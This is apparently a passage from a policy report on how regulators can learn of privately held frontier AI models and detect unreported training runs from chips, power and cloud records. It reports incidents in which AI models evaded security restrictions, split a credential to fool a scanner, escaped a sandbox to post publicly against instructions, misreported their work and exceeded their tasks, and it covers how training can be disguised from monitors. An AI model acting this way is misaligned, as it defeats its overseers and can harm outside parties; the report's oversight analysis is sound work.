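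Congress could pre-empt the state laws, meaning override them with a federal law. Trump promised a "minimally burdensome" national framework in a December 2025 executive order, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. The consultancy EY describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would pre-empt state laws on the development of AI models but leave states free to regulate how people use them. In return, frontier developers would face federal requirements for audits, transparency reports and incident reports.

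The current Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems by 4 November, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). Later that month, Crowell & Moring wrote that the three state laws had created a "de facto national standard" for safety and incident reporting, and that the incoming congressional majorities had promised federal action.

If Congress passed the bill as EY describes it, New York would probably lose its register, because the duty to register applies to companies that develop frontier models. EY's summary does not mention a federal register to replace it. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting and send New York copies of their reports, but the act has no similar arrangement for registration.

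## Models held privately: how they become known and what proves their status

New York's register will not name models and its reports on internal use are confidential, so the public learns about unreleased frontier models mostly from the companies that built them, usually when a company announces a result or explains an accident. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several such models in 2026. Authorised access to a model shows that its developer has released it to at least some outsiders, but outsiders have no comparable way to show that a company has no private models.

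### Private models disclosed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. The public did not learn how staff had been using the model until 20 July, when OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and during limited internal use it kept trying to get around security restrictions, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one case it split a login credential into two pieces so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI suspended internal access, wrote new tests based on these failures and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task. The company restored limited access several weeks before the July post.

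One of these failures left a public trace. OpenAI had given the model a task from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its method to the contest's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. Contestants were building on the work of an unreleased frontier model, although the submission itself was not proof of which model had written it.

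In August OpenAI published ten more mathematical results, this time from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, so outsiders knew about the model a month before any customer could use it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also attributes the Erdős result to "an unreleased model". The company does not appear to have said whether that model later became a product.

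On 8 September, five days after Astra's release began, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that another internal system had produced a proof about the equations of fluid motion. The company described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI (2026) added in posts on X the same day that the model's training was "ongoing", so staff were getting results from it before it was finished. The work had begun on 1 September, according to a company timeline that Willison quotes. Later that month, OpenAI said the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

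The 722 manuscripts followed on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof and says the company is working to release that model "responsibly", but gives no date.

GPT-6.1 Astra became widely known because OpenAI decided not to release it. Rai (2026) reported the company's 28 September announcement in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had planned an October launch, but in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went beyond its authorised task. The announcement did not establish when staff had started using the model.

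The names of later products make GPT-6.1 Astra's status easy to misread. By late October the public could use GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), so a customer who saw "GPT-6.1" in a menu might have assumed that Astra was available too. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". This could be a corrected GPT-6.1 Astra, since Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* had reported that the company would continue to refine the underlying model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not explain how the two are related or connect the new release with the mathematics manuscripts.

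OpenAI also disclosed an incident on 20 September, in which a model in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this was an internal research model and that OpenAI says it was not GPT-6.1 Astra. It could have been the mathematics model, which was still in training earlier that month. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's September statements describe two private models or three.

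Anthropic's disclosure also followed an accident. On 30 July it said that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April. If Anthropic has since released the internal model under another name, outsiders could not easily tell.

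| Private model | How the public learned about it | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Mathematical result in May, safety post on 20 July | About two months between the result and the safety post |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September | One week after the work on the proof began |
| OpenAI's model in the September incident | Incident report on 25 September | Five days after the incident |
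| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled release on 28 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic's internal model | Incident disclosure on 30 July | Up to four months after the incidents |

The information in every row originally came from the developer. Each delay starts at an event that the company chose to mention, so staff may have been using the model for longer.

These disclosures continued an older practice. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of its researchers said the company had no plans to release that model or a similar one in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes another internal model that the company ran on ten research problems in February. Companies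 have a reason to disclose models with impressive results, but a private model with ordinary results and no accidents would probably never be mentioned.

### The stages of release and the evidence for each

A model can stop at any of the stages below, and a developer can skip some of them. External testing is the narrowest form of limited release, but it has its own row because New York's law treats testers differently from customers.

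| Stage | Who can use the model | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | The team developing it | Training records, insider testimony |
| Internally deployed | The developer's staff | Usage records, insider testimony |
| Tested by outsiders | Selected evaluators | An evaluator's report |
| Limited release | Chosen customers or organisations | Access by one of them |
| General release | Anyone who signs up or pays | Independent access |
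| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | A downloadable file with a matching hash |

The first two stages, development and internal deployment, are easy to confuse because the same people may train a model and use it. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, can now block a model from internal use. A dated record of such a decision would show when development ended and internal deployment began, but outsiders don't normally see these records.

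A researcher can easily test independent access by opening an ordinary account, selecting the model and sending it a prompt. The researcher should record the date, country, account type and exact version name, because the company may later withdraw the model or offer it only in some places. An answer shows that the service works, but the researcher may need fingerprinting to check which model produced it.

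For open weights, a hash gives a more exact check. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file with a standard formula. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one parameter produces a completely different one. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights and a downloaded copy has the same hash, the copy is almost certainly identical. The match would not show that the developer's own chatbot uses those weights.

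A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a change log, which helps readers date later revisions. A card is good evidence that the developer has the model, but readers must trust the developer's account of who can use it. A missing card is weaker evidence that the developer does not have the model. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version.

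An evaluator's report shows that someone outside the company used the model, but it may appear late. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web reported the results on 28 September, 25 days after customers began getting access. During those 25 days, the evaluators could have confirmed that a pre-release version existed, but the public could not have used their report to check.

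A regulatory record can also appear before a service is available, as with Apple Intelligence in China, or even before training, as with some EU notifications. Such records show what a company told officials or what officials approved. To prove that a model was released, a researcher still needs evidence that users could access it.

### Why a failed search settles so little

One successful request from an authorised outsider proves that a developer has released a model to somebody, but repeated failed requests do not prove that the model is private. The service might be down, closed to the researcher's country or available only to certain customers. The developer might have retired the model, or the model's name might come from a false rumour.

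Failed searches are even weaker evidence that a company has no private models. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has one, and that a search of its publications, job advertisements and public code would find a trace of it 20% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the company has a private model is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

The search has lowered the estimate only from 50% to 44%. A search for a public service would be much more informative because users have to be able to find the service. If that search would detect an existing service 95% of the time, finding nothing would lower the estimate from 50% to about 5%.

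Even access to a model may not establish its status. A thief who copies a model's weights proves that the model exists, but not that the company released it. A company can also let people try a model under a code name, so that they know they have used something new but not whose it is.

An investigator needs the developer's access records, or reliable testimony from someone who knows their contents, to establish that a particular model is private. Establishing that a company has no private models is much harder, because the investigator would have to account for everything the company has trained.

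### The mathematics manuscripts as evidence

Anyone can read the manuscripts and check the mathematics, but this gives only indirect evidence about the model. OpenAI published versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language designed for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A successful check shows that the steps of a proof follow from its assumptions. Mathematicians still have to check that the Lean version states the intended problem and that the result is new.

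On 7 October, a day after publishing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI removed three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These made up about 2.4% of the total, and reviewers may find more errors in the proofs without Lean versions. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that an advisory group had "confirmed" the breakthroughs, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed the findings.

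The manuscripts do not give a simple success rate either. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family represents one solved problem, the rate is about 9%. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 gives 18%, but this counts alternative proofs and consequences of the same result as separate successes. Errors would lower the 9%, while solutions that OpenAI thought too minor to publish would raise it. The number of attempts is still useful, because the August results did not show how many problems the company had tried without success.

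If most of the proofs are correct, OpenAI very probably has an extraordinarily capable system. A hidden team of mathematicians could hardly have produced so many results in so many fields at once. It is harder to rule out that the proofs came from a publicly available model given more computing power, more attempts or more human help. About 10,000 AI agents worked together for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof. Willison calculated that their output would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so few outsiders could afford to try the same thing with that model. The internal model's real cost is unknown.

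The manuscripts should be cheaper to test. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and it told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Researchers could give the same problems to GPT-6 Astra with a similar amount of computation. Because the solutions are now online, they would have to block internet access and use a version that OpenAI finished training before 6 October. If Astra failed on nearly all of the problems, that would support the claim that a stronger model wrote the proofs.

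Such a test would still be imperfect because OpenAI has not published its prompts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the single-agent claims as "unverified" until they can use the model, according to Engadget. Exceptions to the standard procedure include a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, according to Free Press Journal, which says people edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read.

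The papers contain very little of what a register would need. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's name, and a proof cannot reveal the model's size or training compute. A regulator would therefore have to ask the company whether the model had passed 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The model was also still in training in September, so different papers may come from different saved versions.

### When only part of a model is public

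OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT customers and developers using the API were due to get it "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

On 3 September Astra was therefore in limited release. It entered general release once anyone could pay to use it, but its full cyber capabilities were not generally available. A register that recorded Astra only as "public" would suggest that outsiders could examine everything it can do. A more accurate entry would list each level of access with its date and group of users.

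Anthropic has a similar arrangement, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. The public can use Fable, while Anthropic reserves Mythos for organisations it selects, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). This source is a blog post, so it is only weak evidence for the exact terms of access.

Mythos and Fable share an underlying model, so a register of trained models would list them once, while a register of services could list them separately. Someone who found only Mythos on a list of restricted models might think the public had no access to the underlying model, even though anyone could use it through Fable. But a researcher who tested only Fable would learn little about what Mythos, with fewer safeguards, might do.

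### Studies of internal use and the delay before release

The best-known study of internal deployment is *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The study describes two main dangers. First, a company could use its models to automate AI research, so that each model helps to build the next and progress accelerates where outsiders cannot see it. A model with harmful goals might then pass them on to its successors. Second, a company could use a large private lead to gain economic or political power before governments noticed.

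To reduce these risks, Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set rules on which staff may use a model and for what, set up an internal board to oversee that use, and share selected information with governments. They rely mainly on reasoning and comparisons with other dangerous industries, because companies had published little about internal use at the time of writing in 2025.

The 2026 incidents support part of their argument. During internal use, OpenAI's long-horizon model did things that the company's earlier tests had missed, and it reached a public website without permission. This suggests that a model can affect outsiders before its developer offers it to anyone, which is a good reason for a government to know that it exists. The incidents do not show that a company has secretly accelerated its research or gained political power.

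OpenAI draws a different lesson in its July post, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a developer should start with limited, monitored use and expand access only after fixing what goes wrong. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a new model in-house for a while, but the developer could still tell a regulator about it. Stix and colleagues would presumably want somebody outside the company to know about the trial.

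Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company may assess a model once and then continue to change it, or give it new tools and tasks. An assessment of OpenAI's long-horizon model from before the company suspended it would have described neither the failures nor the new safeguards. A register would need updates during internal use to stay accurate.

No study appears to have measured the delay between internal use and release across the industry, but a few dates give a rough idea. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. The first results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra were published on 1 August and its release began on 3 September, so the delay was at least 33 days. OpenAI was using its mathematics model by 1 September and had not released it by 6 October, a delay of at least 35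 days.

These figures can't be averaged because the GPT-4 figure is counted from the end of training and the other two from the first known use. Leaving out unreleased models would also make the average too low. Suppose a company releases one model after 30 days and another after 60, and has kept a third private for 200 days so far. The average is 45 days for the two released models but 97 for all three, and the second figure will rise until the company releases the third model.

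To measure the delay properly, researchers would need to know when staff first used each model for real work and when the public could first use it. The second date is usually easy to find. Companies rarely publish the first, but they could give it to a regulator in confidence.

### Whistleblower channels

An employee can tell a regulator things that outsiders have no other way to learn, such as a model's internal name and the date staff began using it. The regulator can then ask the company a specific question. Without such a tip, it might have to ask whether the company has any models it should have reported, a question that is easier to answer vaguely.

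The EU's AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. It lets people report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can reply through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act. It bans dismissal and other retaliation, and covers former employees, contractors and job applicants as well as current staff. An employer that punishes someone after a report must normally prove that it had another reason.

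The directive protects people who report breaches, and keeping a model for internal use may not be a breach. To be protected, an employee who reported such a model would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the law, but would not have to be right. Anyone in the world can fill in the form, but an engineer dismissed in San Francisco for doing so could not easily rely on European employment law.

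California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An engineer without safety duties does not get this protection, although California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of illegal conduct.

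New York's general labour law protects current and former employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This should cover an employee who reports that a large developer has failed to register. It is less likely to cover someone who reveals a harmless private model at a company that has registered correctly, since registration does not require the company to name its models. That employee might also break a confidentiality agreement or disclose a trade secret.

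Anonymity is hardest to preserve when few people know about a model. A report that gives the model's internal name reveals little about the sender if 2,000 employees use the model, but if only 12 do, the company can quickly narrow its search, even if the regulator never says who sent the report.

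## Detecting unreported training from chips, power and cloud records

Even without an employee's tip, a regulator can look for the hardware behind a large training run. Tens of thousands of chips have to come from a supplier, sit in a building and draw electricity, all of which leave traces the developer does not fully control. Outsiders can use these traces to find most very large data centres, but they can rarely tell whether anyone trained a particular model there.

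### The chips and power that a run needs

The training compute of a run is:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), it performs about 3.1 × 10^21. A run of 10^26 FLOP, New York's threshold, would therefore need:

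10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips

An H100 draws 700 W, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. Doubling this as a rough allowance for servers, networking and cooling gives 1.4 kW per chip, or about 45 MW for all 32,000 chips in the run. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would need 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW, a tenth as much.

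Other assumptions give much smaller figures. The speed of 10^15 operations per second is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which most frontier training runs now use, as far as Epoch AI knows. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains this and how it estimates the size of data centres. A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer.

| Training compute | Number format | Duration | H100 chips | Power |
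|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 16-bit | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8-bit | 90 days | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8-bit | 180 days | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 16-bit | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |

The largest data centres are far bigger than any of these. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed about 946 MW of computing hardware at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1,246 MW, so a 45 MW run would use less than 4% of the site's capacity. A run using all of the site's chips, equivalent to almost 1.5 million H100s, would reach 10^26 operations in about two days at 40% utilisation.

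A run of this size stood out much more two years ago. In August 2024, the largest site Epoch AI had found was equivalent to 80,000 H100s, and 32,000 chips would have filled 40% of it. The record size has since doubled every seven months, and the same run would now fill about 2% of Colossus 2.

A 10^26 run would therefore no longer stand out inside a large data centre. A separate 45 MW site built for it would be visible in satellite images, but Epoch AI might not list the site, because Epoch generally tracks American sites only above about 100 MW. A run of 10^27 operations in 90 days would need about 450 MW. Few sites are that large, so outsiders would probably know about the building, though not what its chips were doing. A 10^25 run could fit in a building that attracts no attention.

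Investigators could combine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it measures | Who holds it | State of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | Image companies, local governments | Researchers use it routinely |
| Electricity records | A site's consumption | Utilities, grid operators | Proposed for AI oversight |
| Chip sales and export records | Number of chips and their buyers | Chip makers, sellers, customs | Researchers estimate totals from partial data |
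| Cloud records | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Cloud providers | Providers keep them for billing; reporting rules proposed |
| Chip logs and power sensors | What kind of work the chips do | Site operators, or inspectors with access | Experiments |

### Satellite images and permits

AI data centres are recognisable from above largely because they produce so much heat. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Most sites need large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. These units, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

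Epoch AI usually first hears of a site from the news, a company announcement or an existing database. Its researchers then count the cooling units in a satellite image, measure their fans and use the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From this they calculate the power of the computers inside. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Data centres also normally need a permit to run diesel generators, and the application often gives the generators' number and size.

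Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 45 MW would usually mean the true value is between 32 and 63 MW. Larger errors happen when researchers misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

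Estimating a data center's compute is harder than estimating its power, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed its view of the chips at Huawei's site in Wuhu, China. Its estimate of the site's compute fell from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s to 53,000, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW (*AI data centers updates*).

Small sites are a more serious problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. It relies on one small study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies buildings from images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This is thin evidence for a precise limit, but a limit near 10 MW makes physical sense because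 cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, and smaller data centres use the same kind of equipment as hospitals and hotels. On these figures, satellites would detect a dedicated 45 MW site but might miss a 4.5 MW one.

Researchers also miss many large sites. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled about 500 systems from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. Using outside estimates of chip production and ownership, they concluded that their dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. It included about 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of the chips Google makes for itself and none of Apple's. Companies often announce only their largest systems or none at all, and Chinese owners may want to avoid American regulators' attention.

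Pilz and colleagues also checked their dataset against the 25 largest known training runs. They found a plausible supercomputer for about half of the runs, but official confirmation of the system used for only a third. All of these models were published, and people were trying to trace them. The share would presumably be much lower for secret models.

Coverage has since improved. Epoch AI's newer database relies much more on satellite images and permits. Epoch estimates that it covered 45% of global AI compute on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. By late November it listed 99 sites with 15.7 GW of computing hardware. Many of the missing sites are smaller than 100 MW or older than 2024, so they are not necessarily secret.

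Researchers differ on how useful satellite images are. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* replies that images can still verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. Its case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis found differences between what companies had announced and what was visible on the ground. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator could use images to choose which sites to inspect but would need other evidence to learn what happens inside them.

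### Electricity records

A utility can measure a site's power consumption much more accurately than a researcher can estimate it from images of cooling units. It can also see when consumption rises, which an image of the equipment doesn't show. Data centres typically use a lot of power day and night, while most shops and offices use less at night, so an analyst could search a utility's records for customers with high, steady consumption and compare them with a list of known data centres.

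The search would also find many customers with no connection to AI. Koopmanschap and Barten mention refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, factories that run continuously and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and many do no AI training. A small AI cluster drawing 0.1 MW would be hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

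A site with its own gas turbines could be missing from the utility's records, though in the United States it would normally need an air quality permit for them. Even with perfect records, an analyst would learn only how much power a site used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats electricity data as less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments might be more willing to share it with each other.

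### Chip sales and export records

Chip makers know how many chips they have sold and who bought them, but outsiders have to rely on financial reports and analysts' estimates. From such sources, Epoch AI estimated the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The uncertainty can be large. Pilz and colleagues found that public sources supported estimates from 2.5 to 4.5 million for the number of H100s Nvidia had produced by the end of 2024.

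Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be about 30 times the 32,000 in the example, though they are of various types and probably have many owners.

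Export records cover only chips that cross a border legally. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and an exporter that applies for a licence must name the buyer, but smugglers don't apply. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024, enough for three training runs of 10^26 operations at once. Chips that an American company buys in the United States don't appear in export records either.

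New chips would be easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A government could therefore ask a few factories to record each chip and follow it to its first data centre. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and influential proposal for monitoring training, included this kind of tracking to stop anyone quietly collecting a large number of chips. However, millions of chips are already in use, and sales records show where a chip went but not how its owner used it.

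Data centres also need specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests using suppliers' documents to look for hidden sites.

### Cloud customer checks

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft. A cloud provider already knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because it has to send a bill. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, examined three checks that providers could make:

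- identity verification, to establish who the customer is
- compute accounting, to add up how much computation the customer has used
- workload classification, to judge whether the customer is training a model or doing something else.

By the same formula as before, a customer that rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days can perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, so the provider could see that the customer might have crossed the EU's threshold. The provider knows exactly how many chips were rented and for how long, but it has to estimate the utilisation. At 30%, the total would be 0.9 × 10^25, below the threshold.

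In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained certain large models. The proposal did not cover American customers. Such rules also miss developers that own their data centres, because they have no cloud provider to check them.

A developer could try to stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its work among several providers. If it rented 4,000 chips from each of eight companies, no provider would see more than an eighth of a 10^26 run. A regulator could add the records together, but only if it recognised the same customer behind each account and knew that the customer was training a model in all eight places. The customer might also hide its identity by opening each account through a shell company.

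Providers might notice an implausible explanation. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A developer with a popular chatbot could more plausibly claim that it was answering users, which also takes enormous amounts of computation.

### Telling training from other work

When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction. In training, the computer also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, then updates it. These extra steps alter how a chip uses power and memory, so an inspector may be able to detect training without seeing the model or its data.

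In Shavit's more ambitious 2023 proposal, software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model held in the chip's memory. An inspector could later retrieve the copy and ask the developer to prove, from its training records, how it had produced that model. This would connect a chip to a particular training run, which satellite images and sales records can't do. But it would require cooperation from chip makers and developers, and solutions to several technical problems that Shavit left open.

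Researchers have recently tried the simpler task of recognising that training is taking place. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, memory use and power. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads. The method also assumes that the readings are genuine, but an operator that controls the software could forge them unless the chip prevented it.

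An inspector could avoid this problem by using a separate sensor. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program separated training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

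Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training from the program. It detected three disguises at least 99% of the time, even without earlier examples of the disguise being tested. The most successful disguise combined ordinary use of the model with brief training by LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters. The program detected this only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the short dip in power when parameters are updated raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer would need more chips or more time to finish the same run.

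An inspector can record a GPU's supply current during the work an operator has declared and flag any departure from it, without first learning what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

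However, the method depends on honest initial recordings. Kimpson found that if about 90 seconds of training was included in the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor could completely miss training that ran alongside ordinary use. A dishonest operator would have a strong reason to corrupt those recordings. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, on a single chip.

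Fitting sensors to tens of thousands of chips would be expensive, but one meter on a site's main supply might be enough to detect training. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated power data. Using five minutes of data with at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

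At that rate, a site that had no training to hide would cause about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a full day of observation with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per day, and still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre with many chips, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

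None of these methods seems ready for routine inspections. Training can often be recognised from physical measurements, at least when an inspector has access to the chip or the site's power supply, but these measurements do not identify the model. A site that trains for 90 days on 32,000 chips might be making one model with 10^26 operations or ten models with 10^25 each, and only the first would cross New York's threshold.

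### How a run could escape detection

A data centre's size gives an upper limit on how much training could have happened there, but the real amount may be far lower. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it tracks use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, and several customers may share one site. If a developer reports no training at a 500 MW data centre, it may be hiding a training run, or it may be using the capacity to serve many users.

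Training and use may also become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as developers use more computation to improve a model's answers after training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its training producing answers for a program to score. To a monitor, this might look like long periods of answering customers interrupted by short updates, much like the disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp.

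A developer could split a training run across several sites. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already trained large models using chips on more than one campus, according to Pilz and colleagues. Ten sites of 4.5 MW could supply the 45 MW in the example, and each would be below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which makes training slower or more complicated. Baker and colleagues nevertheless consider the growing success of decentralised training a challenge for inspections.

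Better algorithms also shrink the site a developer needs. If compute requirements keep halving every eight to nine months, the rate McKernon and colleagues cite, a model that needs a 45 MW site today would need less than 10 MW in about a year and a half. A government that wanted to find every model with a given dangerous ability would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

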